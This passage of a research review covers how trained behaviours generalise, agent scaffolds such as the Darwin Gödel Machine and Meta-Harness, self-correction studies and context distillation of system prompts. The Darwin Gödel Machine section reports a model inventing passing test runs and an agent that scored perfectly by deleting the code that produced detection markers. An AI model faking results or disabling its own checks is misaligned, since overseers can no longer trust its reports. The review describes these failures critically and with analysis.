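Most training settings change how much of a behaviour a model learns, but not the relationship between how much it learns and how far the behaviour spreads. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) altered the slope of that relationship by at most 0.13. With these settings, a developer can therefore reduce the spread of a behaviour mainly by teaching the model less of it.

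### Early and late layers

The choice of layers to train has a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last layers gave a lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice.

For a worked example, let α be −0.5 in both cases. This value is illustrative, not measured, and real intercepts may differ between early and late layers. If 80% of a model's medical advice is unsafe, its probit is 0.84. The predictions for do-it-yourself advice are then

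- first three layers: −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.84 = 0.03, or 51% unsafe
- last three layers: −0.5 + 0.37 × 0.84 = −0.19, or 43% unsafe

The same calculation gives these results at other levels:

| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe DIY advice, first layers | Unsafe DIY advice, last layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 51% | 43% |
| 95% | 70% | 54% |

With equal intercepts, the lines cross at 50%, and below that point the lower slope predicts more spread. A lower slope alone therefore does not show that training late layers is safer. The researchers checked directly by pairing early-layer and late-layer models whose rates of unsafe advice in the training domain were within two percentage points of each other. Late-layer models gave unsafe advice less often in the other domain in 63.2% of 1,450 comparisons, but the median difference was only about 2 points. The advantage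 was much larger when both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain. In those comparisons, late-layer models did better 94.4% of the time, with a median difference of 28 points.

Sycophancy is an exception, because its rate in a new domain was close to its rate in the training domain, whichever layers the researchers trained. For example, a model that learned to endorse users' mistakes about law endorsed mistakes about finance or sport about as often. The example prompts for both law and medicine have a user state a mistaken belief, so the model may learn to respond to that cue regardless of the subject.

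A developer who trains a model to admit doubt about cooking, for example, would want it to admit doubt about medicine too, so a steep slope would be an advantage. Training only the early layers might help. In OLMo-3-7B, the slope from medicine to extreme sports was 1.15 with only the first three layers trained and 0.82 with all of them. Mukherjee and colleagues also found generally steeper slopes for early layers when they trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, so the pattern is not confined to harmful behaviour. It has not been tested for admitting doubt or in models small enough for a phone.

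## External scaffolds and what they add to a fixed model

With both prompting and training, whether a behaviour appears in a given response still depends on the model. A scaffold can remove that dependence, because ordinary code determines when to call the model and what to do with the result. If the code always prompts the model to check its work, the model will do so on every task, even if it would never have done so unprompted.

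### Loops, memory, checks and search

The simplest scaffold is a loop of draft, criticism and revision. *Self-Refine* (2023) describes a version that needs one model, three prompts and no training. The first prompt has the model write a draft, the second has it give feedback on the draft, and the third has it revise the draft using that feedback. The code repeats the last two steps until a stopping condition is met.

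A scaffold can also make a system seem to learn from failure. In *Reflexion* (2023), an actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and another model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The code stores the reflection and adds it to the context of the next attempt. The weights do not change, so the system retains what it has learned only as text.

Other scaffolds refuse to finish. If the code runs a test suite and calls the model again whenever a test fails, the system appears persistent. Or the code can make several independent attempts and keep one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

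1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The extra attempts help the user only if the scaffold can identify a successful one. If it picks an attempt at random, the chance of success is still 30%.

### One coding task, step by step

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, reusable artifacts such as memories and tools, and a harness that handles verification, retries and recovery. In its worked example, a program needs a function that a new release of a library has removed. The table shows that task going through a retry loop from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system described below. The model's choices are invented for illustration, but the code's responses follow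 the published program.

| Step | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the model the problem and the location of the files | Code |
| 2 | Read the files, run the tests and find the missing function | Model |
| 3 | Write a new test that reproduces the failure, then stop | Model |
| 4 | List the changed files, find only tests and reject the attempt | Code |
| 5 | Restore the original files and start again, with a note that the main source code must change | Code |
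| 6 | Replace the function everywhere, run one relevant test and stop | Model |
| 7 | Find a changed source file and accept the attempt | Code |

The code provides the persistence by allowing up to three attempts, and the model provides the diagnosis and the repair. The loop does not check that the repair works. In Luo and colleagues' example, replacing the function everywhere breaks another feature, which the agent discovers only by running the full test suite. It then undoes the change and adds a small compatibility wrapper. A scaffold that required the full suite to pass would have forced the agent to discover the broken feature.

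Even the check on file names misses some test files. This version of the code recognises a test file only if its path starts with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". It therefore misses "core/tests/test_dates.py", and an attempt that changed only that file would pass.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the DGM, in which coding agents rewrite their own scaffolds. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the DGM tests each change on programming tasks instead. The model inside the agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays fixed.

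The search begins with one simple agent that can run shell commands and overwrite whole files. It then repeats four steps:

1. The code selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written as a feature request.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
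4. The code tests the child on 10 tasks, on 50 more if it can still edit files, and on a further 140 if it is among the best so far. Every child that can still edit files joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of selecting an agent as a parent is proportional to

σ(10(α − 0.5)) / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent. This gives an unpromising design a chance to lead to a good one. Two of the changes on the way to the best agent lowered the score before later changes raised it.

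After 80 rounds, the best agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) solved 50.0% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same tasks. The DGM's changes let the agent view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

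On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is expected, because a search that keeps the highest scorer partly selects for luck on the tasks it uses.

The researchers also ran the search with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
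|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, since without it the SWE-bench score rose by only 3 points instead of 30. When the starting agent made every modification, the score still rose by 19 points, so most of the gain did not require agents to become better at modifying themselves. The remaining 11 points are the evidence for self-improvement, but that evidence is thin because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full SWE-bench run also cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for either of the two restricted versions.

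A good scaffold can work with a model it was not designed for. When run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. Transfer was much weaker on Polyglot, where the best agent improved the scores of two Claude models by only 1.2 and 1.3 points.

Another experiment tried to correct something close to a disposition. When its context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an invented test run with passing results. The researchers ran the search for 150 rounds and scored agents on avoiding this. They detected it using markers that the software added to the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by methods such as removing invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 by deleting the code that wrote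 the markers, which disabled the detector and left the problem unsolved. Selecting scaffolds by score therefore carries the same risk as training against a reward model.

### Automated scaffold design in 2026

The DGM could not change its own archive or its rule for choosing parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure editable too. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

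*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) dropped the rule for choosing parents. It gave a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a folder containing the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier harness, and let the agent decide what to read and change. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours.

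The designer produced much better harnesses when it could read the logs. On a text classification task, the median harness scored 50.0% when the designer could read them, 34.6% when it had only code and scores, and 34.9% when it had code, scores and summaries. On test data, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. It also added less context, at 11,400 tokens compared with 50,800 for the hand-designed harness. Most of the gain in score came from one of the three datasets, which involved predicting criminal charges. On nine datasets not used in the search, the lead was 2.9 points.

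The other results are more modest. A harness that retrieves solved examples raised accuracy on olympiad mathematics by an average of 4.7 points across five models, but a standard keyword search alone gave 3.4 of those points. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long computer tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the new harness, up from 74.7% with the best starting harness. The difference is one or two tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to test it. The spread among existing harnesses is more informative. With the same model, their reported scores range from 58.0% to 81.8%, though the team could not reproduce the highest score from public code.

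Automated design may not always need a frontier model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to edit its own harness and reported comparable results on the same classification task. A search can fail to find any improvement, so when *HERO* (2026) reran Meta-Harness for comparison, it kept the initial harness unless a candidate scored higher.

### Whether a model can correct itself

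These searches all rely on scores from outside the model. Researchers disagree about how much a model can improve its draft by reviewing it without such scores or other new evidence. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after trying. Critics also traced some earlier successes to the use of correct answers to guide the revision.

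Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that the effect of self-correction depends on the task. They had five models revise their answers to several kinds of problem, and the gains were largest on Boolean satisfiability, where the model must find true or false values that meet a long list of conditions. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and changed none of its correct answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, for a small net loss.

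Each revised answer took two or three calls, while each original took one. Stav and colleagues did not test whether using the extra calls for independent attempts would have worked better.

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both kinds of change in 29 open-weight models. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

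(1 − A) · R − A · H

On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B began with an accuracy (A) of 17.4%. When it revised its answers, it corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones (R) and spoiled 19.1% of the right ones (H), for a gain of 25.5 points. With the same R and H but a starting accuracy of 80%, it would have lost 8 points. The break-even point is A = R / (R + H), or about 65% here. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy by revising, even if it corrects wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones, because it has more right answers to spoil. Meta reports about 84% for this model when it reasons step by step, so much of the measured gain may come from a second chance to work through the problem rather than from spotting an error.

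Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. On the reading questions, all five wordings of the revision request lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful requests to switch answers lowered it more.

One possible remedy is to add a gate, a small classifier that uses the model's first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% with a gate. On causal inference, however, a gate left Qwen3-Coder-30B at 56.1%, whereas always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that all the gates were tested on fresh data.

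*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that repeated revision converges as the model becomes less uncertain, but a stable answer can still be wrong. The 2026 studies support the original warning against revising by default, but they also show that the claim that models "cannot" correct themselves was too strong, at least for problems whose answers are easy to check.

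### Small models judging their own answers

A simpler loop only has the model judge whether its answer is correct, so that the scaffold can withhold doubtful answers. In May 2026, Phalod's *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested this on five models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and was then prompted to judge whether that answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" was the measure of its confidence.

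The comparison was with a score that needs no second call, the total probability the model gives to the words of its chosen option. The table shows how well each score discriminates, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Science questions, one call | Science questions, self-check | Common misconceptions, one call | Common misconceptions, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
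| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The self-check helped three models on science questions and none on misconceptions. TinyLlama's value of 0.36 means it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones. A model that answers with a common myth will probably also rate that answer as correct when asked to check it.

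Better discrimination did not always lead to fewer errors. When Qwen2.5-1.5B answered only the half of the science questions it was most confident about, its error rate was 32.1% with the self-check and 29.9% with the one-call score. The two methods can choose different answers, which may explain the reversal. Phalod did not test free-form answers, where a one-call score is harder to define.

### Removing the scaffold

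Deleting a scaffold, like deleting a system prompt, tests whether a behaviour persists without it. Without its retry loop, a coding agent's model will hand in unfinished work as often as it did before the loop was added. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) points out that Reflexion discards its stored reflections at the end of an episode, so a mistake corrected in one episode can return in the next. The paper's own method keeps its rules permanently, but software still has to load them into the context.

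One objection is that users never use the model without its scaffold. Luo and colleagues define competence as a property of the whole agent, and by the same reasoning the whole agent can have a disposition to retry. It retries on unrelated tasks, for as long as the developer ships the code. This is a reasonable way to describe a product, but the retry loop does badly on the third test of a disposition, which is whether the behaviour changes with the facts it should respond to. The loop responds to file names, so it would reject a correct repair if the fault was in a test.

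A rule written in code is better called an "enforced procedure" than a disposition. The model's dispositions still show in how it responds to each call, for example in whether its criticism finds real faults. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its clues in a word game, it changed them in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. The code only required the model to reconsider its clues, so the tendency to change them almost every time came from the model.

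A rule enforced in code does not fade over a long conversation, and a user cannot override it by arguing. But its reliability depends on who can edit the code, as the agent that deleted the DGM's markers showed.

Zhang and colleagues argue that models can never absorb many parts of a scaffold, such as external memory and advanced tools, though they accept that better models have made simpler scaffolds sufficient on current coding benchmarks. Their argument is convincing for a test suite, which weights cannot run, but weaker for the habit of reviewing a draft. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models could recover within a single response from errors inserted into their reasoning, even without special training to reason. Inserted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own, however.

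### Calls, tokens and delay

A draft followed by r rounds of criticism and revision takes 1 + 2r model calls. Suppose each answer has 200 tokens and each criticism has 100. The draft alone requires 200 generated tokens, one round of revision brings the total to 500, and two rounds bring it to 800. At an illustrative speed of 20 tokens per second, the user waits 10, 25 or 40 seconds, plus the time the model takes to process each prompt.

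The delay from running a model several times is harder to avoid on a phone than in a data centre. A data centre can spread independent attempts over several processors, while on a phone they have to share one processor and a battery. On any hardware, criticism of a draft has to wait until the draft is finished.

Longer contexts also take up memory. Each token in the key-value cache of Qwen3-0.6B takes about 115 kilobytes, so the 11,400 tokens that the Meta-Harness classifier adds would need 1.3 GB, more than four times the size of the model's compressed weights. Developers can search for a scaffold once on a server, but the phone has to run the resulting scaffold every time. The DGM's better agents generally cost more to run than its initial agent.

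Zhang gives a formula for deciding whether revision is worthwhile:

value = P(corrected) − λ · P(spoiled) − η · (average extra cost)

Here λ is the harm of spoiling a right answer relative to the benefit of correcting a wrong one, and η is the penalty on computation. The experiments used λ = 1 and η = 0, which ignores the computation used. On a phone, η is larger, so some revisions that raise accuracy will not be worth making. Other revisions are not worth making even at η = 0. When Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its answers to 1,319 mathematics problems, it corrected 27 and spoiled 31, a net loss of four.

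A true-or-false check takes less compute than a revision, because the model processes the question and answer again but generates only one token. The one-call score takes even less, since the software can calculate it from probabilities the model has already produced.

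## Moving a system prompt into the weights

A long system prompt takes up memory in every conversation, and its effect can fade as the conversation goes on. Both problems would disappear if a developer could train the model to behave without the prompt as it behaves with it, which researchers call internalisation. The argument that this should work has four premises:

1. The prompt brings out the behaviour, so the model can already produce it.
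2. Training can make the unprompted model's distribution over responses match the prompted one.
3. The match extends to inputs outside the training data.
4. The trained model can represent whatever the prompted model does.

The student's ability to represent the teacher's behaviour matters most when the teacher is a larger model or uses a scaffold. If the teacher and student are copies of the same model and only the teacher has a system prompt, the main uncertainties are whether training makes the student match the teacher and how far that match generalises.

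### Context distillation

The method comes from Anthropic, where Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wrote a prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. The prompt improved their models' behaviour, but it ran to 4,600 words and probably filled more than half of the 8,192-token context window. They therefore trained a copy of the model to imitate the prompted original, minimising

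D(π₀(y | c, x) ‖ π_θ(y | x))

Here π₀ is the teacher, the original model, which stays fixed and reads the prompt c. The student, π_θ, is trained without seeing the prompt. The training text came from a large general corpus. At each position, the student learned to give the next token the same probability as the teacher did.

Fine-tuning on the prompt itself would be simpler, but it has a different effect from putting the prompt in the model's context. Askell and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63. With that list in its context, a model predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list makes the model more likely to predict similar lists, but doesn't teach it to start its next response with 64.

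Context distillation reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. Human raters preferred the prompted model in about 53% of direct comparisons, which is weak evidence that distillation works slightly worse than prompting.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) generalised the method in *Learning by Distilling Context*. In their version, the student can have a short prompt of its own, and the teacher can reason step by step while the student learns only the final answer. In their simplest test, the teacher's prompt contained a full description of each of ten tasks, with examples, while the student's contained only the raw input. Training raised the student's score for overlap with reference answers from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The student gained about three-quarters of the benefit of the instructions with one-eleventh as many input tokens. The character training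 of Maiya and colleagues is a related method that uses DPO instead of the KL divergence.

### Two directions of the KL divergence

The loss above is the forward KL divergence, which puts the teacher first. The reverse puts the student first. The two agree when the student can match the teacher exactly, but they favour different compromises when it cannot. Suppose a response can begin with one of three tokens, and compare two imperfect students:

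| | "Perhaps" | "Probably" | "Definitely" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad student | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Narrow student | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.39 |

Forward KL weights each token by how often the teacher uses it. The narrow student rarely uses "Probably", which adds 0.49 × ln(0.49 / 0.09) = 0.83 to its total, so forward KL favours the broad student. Reverse KL favours the narrow student because it weights each token by how often the student uses it, and the broad student's frequent use of "Definitely" adds 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.02) = 0.81. Both students have drawbacks for a developer who wants hedging. The broad student expresses certainty 30% of the time, while the narrow student nearly always hedges but mostly with the same phrase.

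In February 2026, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combined reverse KL with text that the student writes itself. The student answers a question without the prompt. The teacher then reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for every next token along the way. Training minimises the average divergence over the tokens of the answer:

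(1/|y|) Σ_t D(π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y_<t)), with y sampled from π_θ(· | x)

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. A student trained only on its teacher's text is never trained to continue from its own mistakes, which it has to do in use. On-policy training covers these cases because the student generates the text it is trained on.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

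Training on a new task often damages abilities the model already had. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to show that forward KL can do more of this damage than reverse KL, even though it penalises a student for dropping anything the teacher does. The simulation represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves and trained a simple model until its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9. A single-curve model lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. A model that began with two curves lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the second curve onto the new task and left the first almost untouched.

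A language model is more like the second case, since it already has many separate kinds of response. In experiments with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model usually made little difference, so they attribute the result to on-policy data. Generating new data at the start of each pass through the training set was often enough to reduce forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) adds that the divergence between the trained and original models on the new task predicts how much the model forgets. On-policy methods learn the task with a smaller divergence.

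Both studies concern reinforcement learning, but Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B students to imitate a 7-billion-parameter teacher that had a system prompt for detecting harmful content. The student trained on-policy scored about 4 points higher on unrelated medical questions than the one trained off-policy.

### Results with system prompts

The main tests of on-policy context distillation used system prompts that other researchers had optimised for medical questions and for classifying harmful posts. These are the accuracies on 500 medical questions:

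| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The on-policy student did best in every row, although its lead on Llama-3.1-8B was within sampling error. On harmful posts, Llama-3.2-3B's score rose from 30.7% to 83.1% with on-policy training and 83.3% with off-policy training, compared with 69.5% with the prompt.

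All the students outperformed their prompted teachers. A student that only copied the effect of the prompt on Llama-3.2-3B would have scored 66.4%, the same as the prompted model, so training must have done something else as well. The students may have outperformed their teachers partly because the prompt was a poor fit for the model. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Llama-3.2-3B test with a system prompt optimised for that model. The prompted model then scored 73.2% and the trained student 74.8%.

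Another possible cause is that training makes the student's choices less random. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, trained Qwen3 on mathematics with different texts in the teacher's context. Correct solutions raised accuracy on competition problems by 10.6 points. An instruction to be brief raised it by 17.5 points and an instruction to commit to one approach by 16.9, though neither contains any mathematics. Both instructions made the teacher's next-token probabilities much more concentrated. An instruction to question every step had little or no effect on that concentration and raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. This instruction is the closest of the three to a disposition to check one's work, but the scores do not measure whether the student questioned its steps more often.

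The same doubt applies to the medical results. A model can answer more multiple-choice questions correctly without acquiring any new tendency, so these tests are better evidence of accuracy than of disposition.

### Borrowed notes and moving teachers

Ye and colleagues also distilled notes that a model had written for itself. Qwen3-8B attempted mathematics problems, wrote down general lessons without seeing the correct answers, and collected them into a context of up to 16,384 tokens. The notes helped Qwen3-8B, but pasting them into the contexts of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B made those models less accurate. Both improved when they were instead trained on the probabilities Qwen3-8B produced with the notes in its context.

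This matters on a phone, where maximum-length notes would need about 1.9 GB of cache at the rate calculated for Qwen3-0.6B. So a text that fails as a prompt for a small model may still be useful in a larger teacher's context. But the comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from the notes and how much from the larger teacher.

The teacher in these experiments stayed frozen. When the researchers used the student's current weights for the teacher instead, training became unstable. Each update then changes the target that the student is trained to match, so errors can build up. Accuracy on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, was 53.9% with the frozen teacher and 18.8% with the updated one. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 56.8% with the frozen teacher and 50.0% with the updated one.

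### Copying confidence without the reason for it

Matching its teacher can also harm a student. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted uses of ten words that often mark doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used 182.5 of these words per response and scored 30%. With the full solution in its context, the same model used 8.8 per response and scored 98%.

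The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses, written either unaided or with the solution in view. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on those written with the solution in view. The confident responses made sense for a teacher that could see the solution, but the student learned the confidence without having the solution.

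Kim and colleagues tested whether losing the words caused the harm by penalising those words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Performance fell again, though by less. They also found a larger drop when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's. In that setup, a student that becomes more confident makes its teacher more confident too, which may help explain the instability that Ye and colleagues saw.

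On-policy training does not prevent this. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five models that reason at length before answering, and gave the teacher the solutions. All five did worse on competition mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen3-1.7B, which started at 37.2%. It rose to 39.2% with a larger teacher that saw only the problem, and fell to 35.0% when the same teacher also saw a solution. Models trained with a teacher that saw solutions produced fewer expressions of checking, backtracking and hedging, even relative to response length.

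Unlike a worked solution, a system prompt that says to flag doubtful answers adds no facts, so it gives the teacher no special reason for confidence. But many system prompts also contain product details or reference material, and a student could learn to sound sure about these without remembering them accurately. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) changed the teacher's context and found that even irrelevant text can have an effect. A developer therefore cannot assume that distillation transfers only the effects of the prompt that they want. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues found in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that the best context depended on both the task and the student's capacity.

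### Behaviour the student never starts

The model can already produce the behaviour when the prompt is present, but on-policy training needs the behaviour, or at least its beginning, to appear without the prompt. Hao and colleagues tested this on problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, though it did much better with helpful context. The student learned a good deal from off-policy distillation but very little from on-policy distillation.

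They then trained a model on invented facts whose answers were 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens long. The off-policy student quickly learned answers of all four lengths, while the on-policy student learned the shortest first and the longest last, because it received useful training on the end of an answer only after it had begun to produce the start.

A one-word hedge should therefore be easier to distil on-policy than a routine such as solving a problem a second way and comparing the results. Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the student writes most of the response and the prompted teacher rewrites only the passage that needs correcting. This method beat both kinds of distillation on mathematics, coding and agent tasks, but it requires the model to locate its own errors.

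### Whether the match extends to new inputs

A student can imitate its teacher perfectly on the training data and still learn the wrong rule. Snell and colleagues trained a student to associate index numbers with tasks, such as "[0]" with judging the sentiment of a text and "[1]" with deciding whether it was about sport. In one version, each number always appeared with the same kind of text. The student scored 68% with the right number and 61% on the text's usual task even when the number called for a different one. It had mostly learned to recognise the text and ignore the number. When the researchers mixed the kinds of text across numbers, the student scored 70% with the right number and 16% with the wrong one.

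A student model that learns to hedge from medical questions alone may learn to hedge only on medical questions. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a general version of this risk. If a model contains several policies that apply under different conditions, training may change which one it expresses without changing the policies. The demonstrations are deliberately artificial, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

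The most direct evidence on behaviour comes from *Latent Harness* (November 2026), in which Li, Di and colleagues distilled instructions of at most 60 tokens, for example to verify an answer independently or to break a problem into numbered steps. They froze the weights of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained a small correction to each layer's output, which is similar to LoRA and adds no tokens to the context. They measured accuracy and also counted signs of the behaviour itself, such as the number of steps in a response.

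The instructions clearly improved accuracy in only 10 of 49 combinations of instruction, model and task. The trained correction kept at least half of the improvement in eight of those ten. The behaviour also carried over. In one case, the correction raised the average number of steps from 0 to 4.6, compared with 4.5 under the instruction. Adapters trained on correct answers reached the highest accuracy but left the behavioural counts unchanged, so a rise in accuracy is poor evidence of a new disposition.

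Some behaviour also carried over to new tasks. Without further training, the correction for verifying answers raised the checking score on science questions from 0.027 to 0.727, close to the 0.740 that the instruction produced. Accuracy did not improve. On school mathematics, the instruction to verify lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by 10.7 points, and the trained correction reproduced the checking and lowered accuracy by 6.7 points.

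Li and colleagues counted patterns in the text, and such counts cannot distinguish a real check from a sentence that resembles one. Their results therefore support the claim that a visible habit can extend to new tasks, even in a model small enough to run on a phone. They are much weaker evidence that the student will check when checking would help.

### Restoring the prompt

If distillation has moved everything the prompt did into the weights, restoring the prompt should change very little. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 combinations of model and task after on-policy distillation. Restoring the prompt made the student perform worse in eight of them. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.8% to 65.3% on medical questions, below the 73.2% it had scored with the same prompt before distillation. Of the questions it had answered correctly without the prompt, it got 15.7% wrong with the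 prompt. In some of the other combinations, the prompt made little difference. In the rest it still helped, which suggests that the student had absorbed only part of it.

The training loss leaves room for this, because it covers only what the student does without the prompt. The same weights also determine what it does with the prompt, and nothing keeps that behaviour in place. One possible mechanism, which Wang and colleagues did not test, is that the effect is applied twice. Suppose that the prompt changes the model's next-token scores from z_def to z_sys, and that training adds the same difference to the weights' output. With the prompt restored, the scores become

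z_sys + (z_sys − z_def)

which is the formula for contrastive decoding with α = 1. Exaggerating a prompt in this way can help or harm, depending on the model and task, and the effect of restoring a prompt varies too.

The proposed remedy, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

β · D(π_θ(y | x) ‖ π_θ(y | c, x))

This term holds the student's unprompted distribution fixed and pulls the prompted distribution towards it, which requires one more pass through the model per training step. On Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on medical questions became 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it, and the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was added fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. That share fell in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average drop across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. In a separate test, the extra term helped a model trained on medical questions keep its ability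 to classify harmful posts, which had declined substantially under ordinary on-policy distillation.

On average, restoring the prompt can change the probability of a correct answer by at most √(D/2), where D is the average divergence in the new term. If D is 0.02, the average change is at most 10 percentage points. This limit is mathematically guaranteed for the inputs over which D is averaged, but may not hold for new ones.

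The remedy is less suitable when the prompt still improves the model's performance. In one game, a student won 73.4% of the time without the prompt and 86.5% with it. After anchoring, it won 74.5% without the prompt and 70.1% with it, so the method removed all of the prompt's benefit and built very little of it into the weights. Each configuration was trained only once, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

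Llama-3.2-3B scored slightly higher after training than it had with the prompt, so the harm from restoring the prompt does not refute the claim that training can match the prompted model's responses. But the harm is evidence against the stronger claim that the student contains the instruction in the way a person remembers a rule. Anchoring does not settle whether it does, because a model could pass the test by learning to ignore the prompt. Before relying on anchoring, a developer should check that the student still follows other system prompts.

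### Adapters generated from a text

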